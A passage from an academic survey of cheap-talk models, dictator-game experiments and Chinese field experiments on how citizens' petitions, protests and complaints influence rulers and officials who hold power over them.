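The table shows the most that talk can achieve, and people may achieve less. If the ruler ignores every message, the citizen has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if she doesn't, the ruler is right to ignore them. They can get stuck like this even when b is 0. Sobel and Crawford expected people to settle on the most informative arrangement, since both sides prefer it before they know the facts. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel 2007) describes later work that supports this. Even a small chance that the citizen always tells the truth and that the ruler takes her literally tends to rule out the uninformative outcome wherever a better one exists. Citizens whose ruler has ignored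 petitions for years therefore have some reason for hope, unless b is above 0.25, when no better outcome exists.

### Proof, and complaints that more than one person hears

The citizen in the example is somewhat credible because too much water would flood her fields. If she were asking for money, she would want as much as possible however bad the drought was, so she would always send whichever message brought the most. Sobel notes that cheap talk conveys nothing when every type of sender wants the same response. A ruler therefore has more reason to believe complaints about things people can have too much of, such as water, medicine or police patrols, than requests for cash.

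Much of the difficulty disappears when citizens can prove their claims. Suppose each citizen can prove that her drought is no milder than she reports, for instance by taking an inspector to a dry well, but cannot fake a worse one. The citizen with the worst drought will provide proof, because otherwise the ruler would assume her drought was average. The ruler would then assume that anyone still silent had a milder drought, so the citizen with the next worst provides proof too, and so on. The ruler learns how bad every drought is, even though citizens still want more than it would like to give. This depends on the ruler knowing that every citizen could have provided proof. If some wells are too remote to inspect, the ruler cannot tell whether a silent citizen has a mild drought or a severe one she cannot prove.

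A second audience can also keep people honest. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons found that a sender who would lie to either of two listeners in private may tell the truth to both in public, because a lie that helps with one hurts with the other (summarized in Blume, Lai and Lim 2017, *Strategic Information Transmission*). A farmer who wants more water might tell an official privately that the land is turning to desert, but would hesitate to say so in front of the bank that holds the mortgage. The bank's presence makes the farmer more believable, even though the bank poses no threat to the ruler. But a second listener can also give an otherwise honest sender a reason to lie.

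### Why a large crowd may convey nothing

If each of a million citizens has a rough idea of whether a policy is harmful, their combined information should be very accurate. *Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017) showed that petitions and protests can still fail to convey any of this information to the ruler, however many citizens are informed and even if they almost agree with the ruler.

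Suppose, for example, that a policy is as likely to be harmful as harmless. Citizens want the ruler to drop it if it is more likely than not to be harmful, while the ruler wants to be at least 60 percent sure of the harm first. Each of 1,000 citizens has had a good or bad experience of the policy, and each experience points to the truth 52 percent of the time. At first, citizens march if their experience was bad and stay at home if it was good. If 502 march, the ruler can work out that the policy has about a 58 percent chance of being harmful, and keeps it. If 503 march, the chance is about 62 percent, and the ruler drops the policy.

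Suppose a woman had a good experience. Her decision changes the outcome only if exactly 502 other people march. In that case, there are 502 bad experiences and 498 good ones, including hers, so the policy is probably harmful and she wants the ruler to drop it. She should therefore march. Everyone else with a good experience can reason the same way. If they all march, the ruler sees a full square whether or not the policy is harmful, learns nothing and keeps the policy.

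Having more citizens doesn't help. With a million citizens, the ruler would change its mind at 500,003 marchers instead of 503, and the woman's reasoning would be the same. Yet if the policy were harmful, about 520,000 of the million would have had bad experiences. The citizens' combined experiences would settle the question almost beyond doubt, but protest doesn't convey that information to the ruler.

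A single experience is too weak to outweigh what the woman can infer from the size of the crowd. If experiences pointed to the truth more reliably, hers could outweigh it, and she would stay at home. In this example, experiences would have to be right at least about 55 percent of the time, or 75 percent if the ruler wanted to be 90 percent sure. When their information is precise enough for the degree of conflict, a growing crowd can reveal everything citizens collectively know.

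The ruler could also solve the problem with a promise, if citizens could believe it. If it promised to drop the policy whenever at least 501 people marched, the woman's choice would matter only if the other citizens were almost evenly divided, so she could safely follow her own experience. *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests* (Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, 2020) points out that elections work better than protests because their rule is fixed beforehand. A ruler facing exactly 501 marchers, however, would be only 54 percent sure that the policy was harmful and would want to break its promise, so citizens have no reason to believe it. Acemoglu and Robinson's elite had the same commitment problem with taxes.

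Citizens can also compare experiences before deciding whether to march. A group of neighbours who have nearly all had good experiences knows much more than any one of them, and if the group is large enough, it will stay at home even when a large crowd is protesting elsewhere. Battaglini and colleagues point out that a government that shuts down social media during unrest may therefore lose information as well as making protest harder to organize. In their experiments with laboratory participants and online workers, sharing did make protests more informative. Talk among citizens, which the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell called horizontal voice, can make complaints to the ruler more believable without making them more threatening.

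Most people asked to sign a petition probably don't work out what would follow if their signature were decisive. The result is still a reason not to assume that a ruler can find the truth by counting signatures. If signing takes no effort and carries no risk, and everyone who slightly dislikes a policy signs, the count shows little about how much harm the policy does.

### How the cost of protest makes it believable

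The burden of speaking serves no purpose in Clark, Golder and Golder's game, but it can be useful when the ruler is unsure of the facts, because bearing it shows that the citizen has a serious complaint.

Suppose a government closes a clinic. People who live far from the next one lose 5, and those who live near it lose 1. A letter costs nothing, so both groups will write that the closure is a disaster. A journey to the capital costs 2, so if going would get the clinic reopened, only the people who lose 5 would go. The official who meets them has nothing to fear from them, but knows they wouldn't have come about a minor inconvenience.

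Most people can expect a protest to succeed or fail without them, so they are tempted to stay at home. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann 1993) showed that self-interested people may still take part, and that a leader can learn from how many do. Some extremists protest whatever they know, to push the leader their way, while others stay at home, hoping the leader will decide without good information. Moderates who hardly care which policy wins don't bother to protest. The protesters who inform the leader are the remaining moderates, who care enough to act but would have stayed at home if their own experience had been different.

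The leader therefore has to subtract the extremists from the turnout. If about 3,000 people march against every budget, a march of 3,200 shows that about 200 others were worried enough to join. The leader changes policy when this second number is large enough. A small protest by people who rarely protest can be more persuasive than a large one by people who always do. Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (1995) extends the idea by letting people also march in support of the existing policy, so that a leader learns from who stays away on each side.

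Ekmekci and Lauermann (2019), in *Information Aggregation in Large Protests*, added costs of this kind to Battaglini's model, along with activists who turn up regardless of the facts. They found that without costs the limit is much the same, and no information gets through if people's experiences are too imprecise or the ruler's interests too different. With costs, whether information gets through depends on how much evidence it would take to change the ruler's mind, and the difference in interests is no longer decisive. A ruler with quite different priorities may still learn from a protest if already close to changing course.

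However, if the number of activists at such protests is too unpredictable, the ruler learns little from turnout and rarely responds, so people with real information stop coming. A small increase in this unpredictability can make participation by informed citizens collapse altogether. Politicians can exploit this by claiming that protesters are paid. Ekmekci and Lauermann mention that Donald Trump said this of people protesting against a Supreme Court nominee, and that Viktor Orbán made similar claims. If officials believe such claims, they have a reason to disregard even a very large crowd.

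Citizens can also communicate by publicly giving up something they value. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2005) builds on work by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks, who let the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model publicly destroy some of her own money. This can let her communicate more to the receiver. Hunger strikes may work partly in this way, though they usually also threaten a government with embarrassment.

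Whether people protest depends on what they would lose by protesting as well as on how much they have been harmed. A day in the capital may lose a labourer the week's food and a pensioner very little, so a ruler who relies on turnout will hear less from people who can't afford to come. If protesters risk prison, those who come will be very credible, but many people with serious complaints will stay at home.

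### Advisers who want the same thing as the ruler

Banerjee and Somanathan's *A Simple Model of Voice* (2001) starts from the possibility that citizens and rulers want the same outcome but disagree about how to reach it. In the model, members of a group can influence its leader only by supplying information. The leader cannot reward or punish them for it or promise to act on it, and always chooses what seems best given the evidence. In the paper's paraphrase of Hirschman, voice lets members be "influential while remaining deferential".

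Suppose a ruler sets spending on flood defences, on a scale from 0 to 1, equal to its estimate of the chance of a flood, which is 0.3. An engineer who had put the chance at 0.5 takes a reading that is three times as likely if a flood is coming as if it isn't, and raises her estimate to 0.75. If she reports the reading, the ruler's estimate rises to about 0.56. That is closer to her own, so she reports it. But if the ruler had started at 0.9, the reading would raise its estimate to about 0.96, further above her 0.75. She would then keep the reading to herself, even though they both want the right amount of protection.

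When people can hide information but not invent it, the leader hears mainly from those who think the leader should move in the direction their evidence points. Banerjee and Somanathan conclude that voice then tends to moderate policy, because a complacent leader receives warnings and an alarmed leader receives few reports that would add to the alarm.

Voice works less well when people can invent readings. Someone who thinks a flood is very likely will report a false reading to a ruler that puts the probability at 0.3. A large and divided population contains many such people, and a ruler that doesn't know who they are can't tell their reports from real ones, so it ignores them all. The exception is a ruler that already believes a flood is almost certain. Hardly anybody wants to raise its estimate further, so people have little reason to lie to it. It can therefore trust a warning, which makes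 its belief even more extreme.

If people cannot lie, making it harder to report only reduces the number of reports, but if they can, it may increase useful communication, because people who feel less strongly no longer bother to invent things. Small groups also do better if their members know one another well enough to discourage lying. A ruler is therefore more likely to learn from ten engineers whose views it knows than from a million anonymous messages, provided the ten aren't afraid of it.

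### What each kind of ruler can learn

An indifferent ruler wants to send the same amount of water no matter how severe the drought is, so neither better evidence nor a more arduous protest will help the district.

Reporting the drought can even harm the citizens who report it. Suppose the ruler wants them off their land so it can build a power station. If they report that the whole district depends on one well, they show the ruler the easiest way to drive them out. They would do better to keep quiet or claim to have plenty of water, and a ruler that understands this will not believe them. Sobel notes that a receiver can learn only if it shares some interest with the sender, which seems at first to rule out communication with enemies. A ruler that is indifferent to the citizens, rather than hostile, would still heed a warning about its own property.

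How much citizens can tell a partly aligned ruler depends on the weight it puts on their welfare. Suppose it gives weight w to the district and 1 − w to its other projects. The district loses (a − t)², where t is now the extra water it needs and a is the extra water it gets (a cut if negative). The other projects lose 0.3 for each unit of water sent to the district. The ruler then prefers to send b = 0.15(1 − w)/w less than the district needs. Communication depends only on this gap, so the earlier limits apply.

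With w at three quarters, b is 0.05 and the ruler can distinguish three messages. With w at one half, b is 0.15 and the ruler can distinguish two. Below three eighths, b is above 0.25 and the ruler learns nothing. A ruler that gave the district a weight of one third would send more water to a district it knew to be drier, but it would ignore everything the citizens told it. The exact figures depend on the invented cost of 0.3, but in general a ruler can have some concern for its citizens and still ignore their unsupported complaints. Proof would still work on this ruler, because it would act on the truth if it were sure of it. Citizens who face such a ruler may therefore gain more from thermometers, photographs and independent inspectors than from a larger petition.

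A well-meaning ruler that agrees with citizens about what is good for them has b = 0. The citizens have no reason to exaggerate, so the ruler can take them at their word. In expectation, a true message either helps the ruler or makes no difference, because the ruler can always do what it would have done without the message. The off-switch game, a model of when a machine would let a person turn it off, relies on the same principle.

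Good intentions remove the conflict of interest only if the ruler and the citizens also agree on what a good outcome is. If a well-meaning ruler is wrongly sure that farmers are better off with less water than they want, the farmers have the same reason to exaggerate as they would under a selfish ruler, and the ruler has the same reason to discount what they say.

The ruler may also be too sure of itself to learn from complaints. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a policy is harmful, and that a complaint is three times as likely if the policy is harmful as if it isn't. One complaint would raise its estimate only to about 3 percent, but five independent complaints would raise it to about 71 percent. If the ruler instead believed that people complain just as much about good policies as about bad ones, no number of complaints would change its estimate. Citizens would first have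 to convince such a ruler that they complain less when its policies are good.

### A ruler that already knows

All of this assumes that citizens know something the ruler does not. A ruler with a meter in every field and a transcript of every conversation might know about the drought before anyone complained. It would learn nothing new from a complaint, as in Clark, Golder and Golder's basic game. A well-meaning ruler that agreed with its citizens about what they needed would already have sent the water, so if none had come, they could conclude that it wanted something else or disagreed with them about their needs.

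A ruler's partial knowledge can make citizens' messages less useful. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gave the receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model a rough measurement of its own, and found that this can reduce how much the sender reveals. A ruler with its own measurement pays less attention to what the citizen says, so she can exaggerate with less risk of getting far too much water, and her words become less reliable. Sometimes the ruler loses more information from her than it gains from the measurement, and both end up worse off.

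Meters also record only some of what matters. They can show how dry a field is, but not whether the family that farms it would rather have more water or help moving away. If the ruler can't work this out from what it observes, the family still has useful information to give. But a ruler that must pay for what the family requests has reason to wonder whether the family is overstating its need.

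## Laboratory experiments on asking someone who holds all the power

The models of cheap talk take the ruler's concern for its citizens as given, so a message can matter only through the facts it conveys. But people's concern for others is less fixed, and someone who would never look for a stranger to give money to may still give some when a stranger asks. Economists study this with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division.

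In the usual dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the recipient stays silent. Letting the recipient send a message first makes the game one of the cleanest tests of voice without leverage. The recipient cannot refuse the division, leave or retaliate, and neither player learns who the other is, so the message cannot work as a threat. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the division, leaving both players with nothing, so a request for half may be a warning.

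Standard theories predict that a request won't change how much a dictator gives. A dictator who cares only about money will give nothing. One who also cares about fairness will give the amount that seems fair, whatever the request, because asking doesn't change the sum to be divided or anyone's options. If gifts do vary with requests, these theories are incomplete.

### Asking for half and asking for more

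Yamamori, Kato and colleagues (2004), in *Voice Matters in a Dictator Game*, tested this prediction with 39 pairs of students at the University of Tokyo. One student in each pair, the dictator, had 1,000 yen to divide. The other, the recipient, could state the smallest amount he or she was willing to receive, or stay silent. Before learning the recipient's choice, each dictator wrote down how much to give in response to silence and to each possible request from 0 to 1,000 yen, in steps of 100.

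Requests made a large difference. In the raw data, the average gift was 126 yen when the recipient said nothing, 315 after a request for 500 and 172 after a request for the whole 1,000. A request for only 100 brought an average of 77 yen, less than saying nothing, because most dictators gave exactly what a modest recipient asked for.

The averages combine three patterns. Nine dictators gave nothing, or almost nothing, whatever the request. Sixteen typically matched requests up to half, then gave less as requests rose above that. The other fourteen also matched requests up to half, but gave about half to people who asked for more. In the published version, *Voice matters in a dictator game* (2007), Yamamori and colleagues add that every dictator who cared about the recipient at all also reacted to the request.

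The design may exaggerate the effect. Dictators who write twelve answers side by side may feel the answers should differ. The silent recipients had also chosen to be silent, which a dictator could take to mean they didn't much mind what they got.

### A request that tells the dictator nothing new

Andreoni and Rao (2011), in *The power of asking*, avoided both problems by deciding beforehand who could speak and showing dictators only their partner's written message. Each of the 238 participants played two rounds, with a different anonymous partner each time, dividing 100 units worth 10 dollars.

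| Who could send a message | Average gift out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 15.3 |
| Only the dictator | 6.5 |
| Only the recipient | about 24 |
| The dictator, then the recipient | 27.0 |
| The recipient, then the dictator | 30.2 |

The evidence is weakest for the condition closest to a petition, in which only the recipient could write. It had just 20 dictators, and the increase in giving compared with no messages was statistically significant only for requests of half or less. When both could write, the increase was clear. Again, people who asked for more than half received less than people who asked for exactly half, averaging 14.7 against 32.9 across all the conditions.

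Dictators who could send messages but not receive any gave the least. About two in five of their messages expressed remorse, often just by saying sorry. A ruler that explains its decisions at length but takes no questions may therefore treat people worse than one that says nothing.

The requests contained almost no information. Any dictator can guess that the recipient would like half the money, and once Andreoni and Rao accounted for the amount requested, the wording made no measurable difference. So the requests must have worked in some way other than by informing the dictator.

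Andreoni and Rao thought that receiving a request made dictators consider the recipient's position, and they tested this with another 40 people. Before learning their role, each participant filled in two forms, writing a message as a dictator on one and a request as a recipient on the other. Dictators who heard nothing from their partners gave 21.7 on average, compared with 6.5 among those who had not done the exercise. Writing a request, even though nobody would read it, made dictators about as generous as receiving one did.

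It isn't clear whether dictators in this frame of mind care more about the recipient or just find it harder to avoid guilt. Andreoni and Rao mention a 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang in which about half of the dictators chose not to learn how their decision would affect the other player. In a later version by Grossman, half stayed ignorant when ignorance was the default, a quarter when there was no default, and 3 percent when they had to act to avoid the information. Complaints may therefore have much less effect if a ruler has to look them up than if they are delivered directly.

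Either way, this kind of voice changes how much weight the listener gives the speaker, or how uncomfortable it is to give none, rather than threatening or informing the listener. It would not influence a ruler who optimizes a fixed objective.

### Which messages win a favour

If asking works by making the recipient seem real, some messages should work better than others. Andreoni and Rao had too few dictators to say much about this, and the amounts that recipients requested may have distracted the dictators from the wording. Bruttel, Stolley and Utikal (2018), in *Getting a Yes. An Experiment on the Power of Asking*, therefore left out the numerical request and collected nearly 2,000 decisions from 126 dictators in Germany.

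Each dictator had 50 points and met a series of recipients who each had 20. Giving up 10 points, worth 2 euros, added 20 to the recipient's total, so both ended with 40. In the first round, recipients could not send messages, and 31.0 percent of the dictators gave. In later rounds, dictators read a message from each new recipient before deciding, and they gave 47.7 percent of the time. Some of that increase may be due to practice, because the round without messages always came first and giving kept rising slowly afterwards.

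Other students then sorted the messages by content. A humorous message raised the chance of a gift by about 12 percentage points, and one that explained why the recipient needed the money raised it by about 11. A smiley added 8.5 points. Longer messages were more successful, and spelling mistakes hurt, while appeals to equality or decency and the word "please" had no measurable effect. Reminding dictators of their power and responsibility added nearly 25 points among women but did not work on men. Men responded to the argument that giving would increase the total.

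A dictator can learn something from a message about need, although nobody could check it, but jokes and smileys don't help the dictator judge who would benefit most. Bruttel and colleagues think dictators were rewarding recipients for making an effort or cheering them up. If rulers respond to petitions in the same way, hungry petitioners who write badly will be at a disadvantage.

Bruttel and colleagues describe an experiment by Mohlin and Johannesson (2008) in which messages from an outsider increased giving, and messages from the recipients themselves had an additional effect of similar size. They also describe a fundraising experiment at a supermarket, in which solicitors who said "please give" collected much more than solicitors who stood silently. But some shoppers went to another door to avoid being asked.

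### Recipients who can stay out

None of these games includes exit. Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator giving when recipients can opt out*, added a form of it in an experiment with 288 students in Brno, Czechia. The dictator had 375 units (15 euros) and the recipient had 125 (5 euros). The recipient could enter the game or stay out, and if the recipient stayed out, both kept what they had. In one version the dictator could only give, and in another could also take up to 75 units. For comparison, a random device determined whether other recipients entered.

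| | Random entry | Recipient chose to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Giving only: share of dictators who gave | 64% | 50% |
| Giving only: average transfer | 31.8 | 41.7 |
| Giving or taking: share of dictators who gave | 42% | 43% |
| Giving or taking: average transfer | −5.9 | −8.1 |

Choosing to enter made no statistically significant difference to how many dictators gave. Clark, Golder and Golder's model would predict this. A dictator who can only give loses nothing when a recipient stays out, and one who can take loses at most 75 units. Recipients also have to decide before the dictator's choice takes effect, so they cannot threaten to leave if it goes against them.

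Recipients who entered the taking game also risked a loss they could have avoided. 43 percent of dictators took the full 75 units, though they might have seen entry as trust and rewarded it. Entering left recipients about 8 units worse off on average, so exit protected them even though it gave them no influence.

The option to take seems to matter more. With random entry, it reduced the share of dictators who gave from 64 to 42 percent, a drop just short of statistical significance but in line with earlier studies. Abraham and Krčál suggest that the option has less effect when recipients enter voluntarily, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. Since rulers can usually take as well as give, games that allow only giving probably overstate their generosity. The recipients in Brno could not send messages, so the experiment did not test whether being able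 to leave would have strengthened a request.

### A petition about something the ruler needs to know

Battaglini and colleagues tested their theory of petitions with 177 participants at New York University and 721 online workers. In their experiment, citizens' messages could give the policy maker useful information. A computer chose one of two jars at random. The silver jar contained 60 silver balls and 40 gold ones, and the gold jar the reverse. Each citizen saw the colour of one ball and could then send the policy maker the message "Do not choose the Silver Jar". The policy maker learned only how many citizens had sent it, and then guessed which jar the computer had chosen.

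Everyone lost 2 dollars if the guess was wrong. In the high-conflict version, correctly choosing silver earned the policy maker 8 dollars and each citizen 1, while correctly choosing gold earned the policy maker 1 dollar and each citizen 18. Given these payoffs, the policy maker should choose gold only if at least 77 percent sure of it, whereas citizens should want gold unless they are at least 87 percent sure of silver. In the low-conflict version, all the prizes were between 8 and 10 dollars, so the two sides needed nearly the same certainty to prefer gold.

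When conflict was low, most citizens who had seen a gold ball sent the message, and only 12 to 15 percent of those who had seen a silver one did. When conflict was high, 35 to 40 percent of those who had seen a silver ball sent it too. The theory predicted that messages would convey nothing in that case, so citizens were more honest than predicted. But in a group of five, they were still not honest enough for their messages to help. At these rates, a policy maker who received all five messages should have been at most about 69 percent sure of gold. If everyone had been truthful, four messages out of five would have been just enough.

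Policy makers paid less attention to messages when conflict was high. They paid more attention, at least in small populations, when citizens in groups of five had seen one another's balls before deciding. Among the online workers, this sharing also led policy makers to guess correctly more often. Policy makers didn't need to sympathize with the citizens to respond this way, because a correct guess paid them too. The experiment is therefore a better guide than the dictator games to how an unsympathetic ruler might respond, provided the ruler and its citizens want roughly the same thing.

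### Speaking and settling for less

*How does voice matter?* (Ong, Riyanto and Sheffrin, 2012) concluded from ultimatum games that people enjoy expressing their views and are disappointed when it changes nothing. *When words speak louder than actions*, by Ong, Riyanto and colleagues, reports a later experiment that measured how much 354 students in Singapore valued speaking.

Each pair had 20 Singapore dollars to divide. Before the proposer made an offer, the responder could bid up to 4 dollars for the chance to write a message about how to divide the money and why. Half of the responders knew that their message would go only to the experimenter, who had no influence on the offer. Even so, 63 percent of them were willing to pay, bidding 1.72 dollars on average. Among the other half, whose messages would go to the proposer, 82 percent were willing to pay.

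Responders then stated which offers they would accept.

| Responder's message | Number of responders | Lowest acceptable offer | Average offer received |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 7.72 | 9.11 |
| To the experimenter | 25 | 6.52 | 8.80 |
| To the proposer | 30 | 8.43 | 9.13 |

People who had spoken to a powerless outsider would accept $1.20 less than people who had not spoken. People who had spoken to the proposer held out for more, although their messages did not get them better offers. Proposers were already offering nearly half, which left little room for improvement.

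*When words speak louder than actions* explains the difference by what people want to believe about themselves. Rejecting a poor offer is a costly way for people to prove to themselves that they aren't pushovers, and speaking up can give them the same reassurance at lower cost. The paper cites as support an experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues in which many people refused an unfair share even though the other player kept the rest and never learned of the refusal. But responders who accept a poor offer after making their case to the proposer may feel they are agreeing that their opinion doesn't count.

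The groups who spoke were small and consisted of people who had been willing to pay, but the pattern was much the same when those who had bid nothing were left out. In the 2012 experiment, which assigned the chance to speak at random, responders who wrote to the experimenter were also willing to accept smaller offers than the others. This had little effect on outcomes, because most offers were well above the minimum responders would accept. Responders rejected 20 to 23 percent of offers in all three groups.

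The result suggests that a government might also welcome complaints because complaining calms people. In the ultimatum game, the responder's leverage is the right to reject an offer, and responders who had spoken to an outsider were more willing to give it up. A complaints office with no influence over policy might similarly make citizens less likely to strike or protest. Observers could then see complaints rise and unrest fall and conclude that the government was listening, even if it had corrected nothing. The satisfaction of people who complain is therefore poor evidence that complaints work, so the test has to be what the ruler does. A ruler with no reason to fear unrest would gain nothing from calming people, and might close an office that a more vulnerable government would keep for show.

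### From small gifts to government

The stakes in these experiments were small. A Japanese dictator who granted a request for half gave up 500 yen, and a German one gave up 2 euros. Rulers may have to abandon a large project or admit an expensive mistake, and none of these experiments shows how much asking would help when a ruler has that much to lose. The dictators also received their money by chance. Yamamori and colleagues cite Hoffman and colleagues (1994), who found that people gave less when they had won the dictator's role in a simple test. Rulers who believe they earned their position may be similarly less generous.

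Most participants were students, usually paired with other students at the same university. Anonymity makes the game a clean test, but it also removes any history between the players, such as an old quarrel, and any reason for the dictator to think the recipient belongs to a hostile group. A dictator in the laboratory also doesn't hear from a million recipients at once, as a ruler might.

People in these games also give leverage to players who have none and have not asked for it, which a purely self-interested player would not do. Shor (2009), in *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games*, gave proposers 10 dollars to divide and let them decide whether the other player could reject their offer. Of the online participants, 61 percent granted this veto, as did 50 percent of the students. In another version, proposers could keep the whole 10 dollars without the other person ever hearing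 of the game, and many still made an offer that the other person could reject.

These results are hard to apply to rulers mainly because asking seems to work through sympathy, or at least guilt. It had little or no effect on the nine Japanese dictators who gave almost nothing whatever the request, or on the 24 of Bruttel and colleagues' 126 dictators who refused every recipient, including the funny ones. These people may be the closest the experiments come to an indifferent ruler. Most human rulers presumably have some sympathy, though people with less of it may be more likely to gain power. A machine might have none, or it might imitate the sympathetic responses of the people whose writing it learned from. Researchers can examine this possibility by having language models play the dictator.

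## Field experiments on complaints to officials in one-party states

Officials who receive complaints usually have more at stake than a student dividing ten dollars in an experiment. Citizens in a one-party state cannot vote these officials out, but they still have some leverage because officials answer to superiors and have careers to protect, and because crowds can gather in protest. In field experiments in China, researchers have randomly varied some of these pressures and recorded how officials responded.

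### Appeals about pollution that regulators could already see

An official learns from most complaints both that something has gone wrong and that somebody minds. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, separated the two by choosing a problem that officials could already measure. China's environment ministry requires the biggest polluters to run meters that report their emissions every hour. The system covers 24,620 plants, which produce more than three quarters of China's industrial emissions. Local regulators and anyone who visits the provincial websites can see the readings in real time. About a third of the plants nevertheless broke an emission standard in 2019.

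These regulators were close to the imagined ruler with a meter in every field. They could already read each plant's emissions, so all they could learn from an appeal was that someone was displeased, unless they hadn't checked the readings and had missed a violation. A local office could have kept up with the violations, since on an average day only about 1 percent of plants were over a limit. That is less than one plant for each of China's 333 prefectures, the administrative areas between province and county.

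The researchers randomly assigned each plant to one of three groups for May to December 2020. One seventh of the plants received no appeals, five sevenths received private appeals and one seventh received public ones. When a plant in either appeal group broke a standard, a volunteer recruited through an environmental organization complained, following a script whose core content was the same for both groups. For a private appeal, the volunteer sent the regulator a direct message, filled in a form on a government website, called a government hotline or telephoned the plant. For a public appeal, the volunteer posted on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the regulator's account. The volunteers filed 2,941 appeals.

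Plants in the control group broke a pollution standard on about 9.4 days in every 1,000. Private appeals reduced this by 2.3 days, or 24 percent, and public appeals by 5.8 days, or 62 percent. Public appeals also lowered the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' exhaust by 12.2 percent, and a standard measure of pollution in their waste water by 3.7 percent. Private appeals reduced both by much less, and those reductions could have been due to chance. All these averages include the many plants that never broke a standard and so never drew an appeal. Nearly all the fall in violations came from plants that had broken a standard in the seven weeks before the experiment.

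Plants could often stop a violation cheaply. When the researchers accompanied inspectors, they found that almost all the large plants already had the equipment they needed and sometimes switched it off to save energy. After public appeals, plants tended to go far below the limit, as one would expect if they had switched the equipment back on. The appeals also asked regulators only to enforce standards that the central government had set. Asking for a stricter standard, or for the plant to be closed, would have been a much bigger request.

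Regulators could have satisfied the volunteers by moving inspectors from one plant to another, leaving the air no cleaner. To check for this, Buntaine and colleagues assigned 95 percent of plants to receive appeals in some prefectures and 70 percent in others. If regulators were only moving inspectors, plants in the control group would have polluted more where appeals were more common, but there was no sign that they did. Sulphur dioxide in the outdoor air was about 3.5 percent lower in the prefectures with more appeals, though the estimate is imprecise.

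### What an audience adds

Since the public and private appeals contained the same facts, the difference in their effects must come from who else could see them. The researchers tested this more directly by paying a company to add about ten likes and shares to a random half of the Weibo posts. The other posts received fewer than one on average. Regulators replied to about 16 percent of the ordinary posts and 22 percent of the promoted ones, and promotion doubled the average length of their replies. The share of posts that drew a reply with proof of an on-site inspection rose from about 7 percent to nearly 12 percent.

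A regulator learns nothing about a plant's pollution from ten likes on a post, but may infer that other people are watching and could become angry. Since ten likes is a tiny audience, regulators were presumably responding to the public reaction a post might provoke. The visibility of complaints seems to have mattered more than their number. When several people complained privately about the same violation, the plant's later record was no better than after a single complaint of similar severity, although this comparison was not randomized.

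Environmental officials in the provinces of Hebei and Jiangsu explained to the researchers why an audience would worry them. Local politicians, who influence regulators' promotions and want economic growth, informally tell regulators not to endanger production or jobs. But a protest can end the career of a politician or a regulator, so leniency is safer only until a violation attracts public anger.

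Differences between officials fit this account. Heads of environmental bureaus serve five-year terms, and most promotions come at the end of a term. Before the experiment, plants broke the rules more often where the bureau head was in the last three years of a term. During the experiment, those bureau heads responded more strongly to public appeals. Buntaine and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since they could not assign officials to different stages of their careers.

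In a random half of the direct messages, the volunteer added that the case would go to higher authorities if the regulator did not resolve it. This threat did not measurably increase regulators' effort, and a threat to contact local newspapers also had no clear effect. The researchers conclude that fear of superiors does not explain their main results. This evidence is fairly weak, however. Higher authorities could already see the same meter readings, and probably only a few hundred messages threatened to involve them, which is too few to rule out a modest effect.

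### Requests to county governments

Threats did matter when the official's superiors were less likely to know about the problem. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, wrote to county governments in the name of a man seeking Dibao, a cash benefit for households below a locally set income. The man explained that he and his wife had lost their jobs and were supporting his sick mother and a son at school. The neighbourhood committee had told him he wasn't eligible, so he asked the county to help his family get the benefit.

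A quarter of the letters contained nothing else. To each of the others, the researchers added one of three statements at random. In the first, the man mentioned that people around him were in the same situation, and that if the county couldn't help, "we'll try to figure out what we can do together". In the second, he warned that he would have to report the problem to higher officials. In the third, he described himself as a long-standing member of the Communist Party who had always followed its leadership.

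The researchers managed to post the letter on 2,103 county web forums and checked for replies over the next 20 working days. The table shows the outcomes as percentages of the counties in each group.

| Added to the request | Any reply, where the letter was posted | Reply visible to the public, where posted | Full information on how to apply, where posted | Any reply, all 2,869 counties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
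| Nothing | 32 | 21 | 18 | 23 |
| Hint of collective action | 42 | 32 | 25 | 31 |
| Threat to tell superiors | 40 | 26 | 23 | 30 |
| Claim of party loyalty | 36 | 25 | 18 | 26 |

Chen and colleagues report that about one third of counties responded at baseline, which is the 32 percent in the first row (166 replies to the 519 plain requests they posted). They also report that 77 percent of the counties assigned a plain request gave no response. This is higher than the 68 percent implied by the first row because it includes counties that never received a letter, either because they had no forum or because their website failed. The 32 percent figure is the better measure of how officials treat a request that reaches them. Both threats raised the reply rate whether or not the counties that received no letter are included, so the result doesn't depend on which counties had working forums.

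The researchers kept the hint of collective action very mild because they worried about provoking a strong reaction. Most people who commented on the design beforehand expected the hint to have no detectable effect, but it raised the reply rate by 10 percentage points. The threat to tell superiors raised the rate by 8 points, and the difference between the two effects could easily be chance.

Counties made 76 percent of their replies to the hint of collective action publicly visible, compared with 66 percent for the plain request and 64 percent for the threat to go to higher officials. A public answer also reaches the writer's neighbours, which is useful if they might soon act together. Chen and colleagues suggest that officials threatened with a complaint to their superiors wanted to settle the matter without spreading bad news about themselves.

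The third addition is a rare test of loyalty in something like Hirschman's sense, because the man was a committed member who complained from inside. Some theories of dictatorship predict that he would get better treatment, since rulers depend on a core of supporters and must keep them content. The reply rate was 4 percentage points higher than for the plain request, a difference that was not statistically significant. He was no more likely than an ordinary citizen to receive full information on how to apply.

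Claiming loyalty may still help. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of nearly 10, and the claim brought more replies in counties with active forums. The man also had no way to prove his party membership, and someone with real influence in the party would hardly need to ask for poverty relief on a public website. Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary members are far from belonging to the group whose support the leadership needs. Still, hinting at trouble raised replies significantly more than claiming loyalty did, and an official who wanted to answer the most deserving or most devoted citizens would have had no reason to prefer the man who made that hint.

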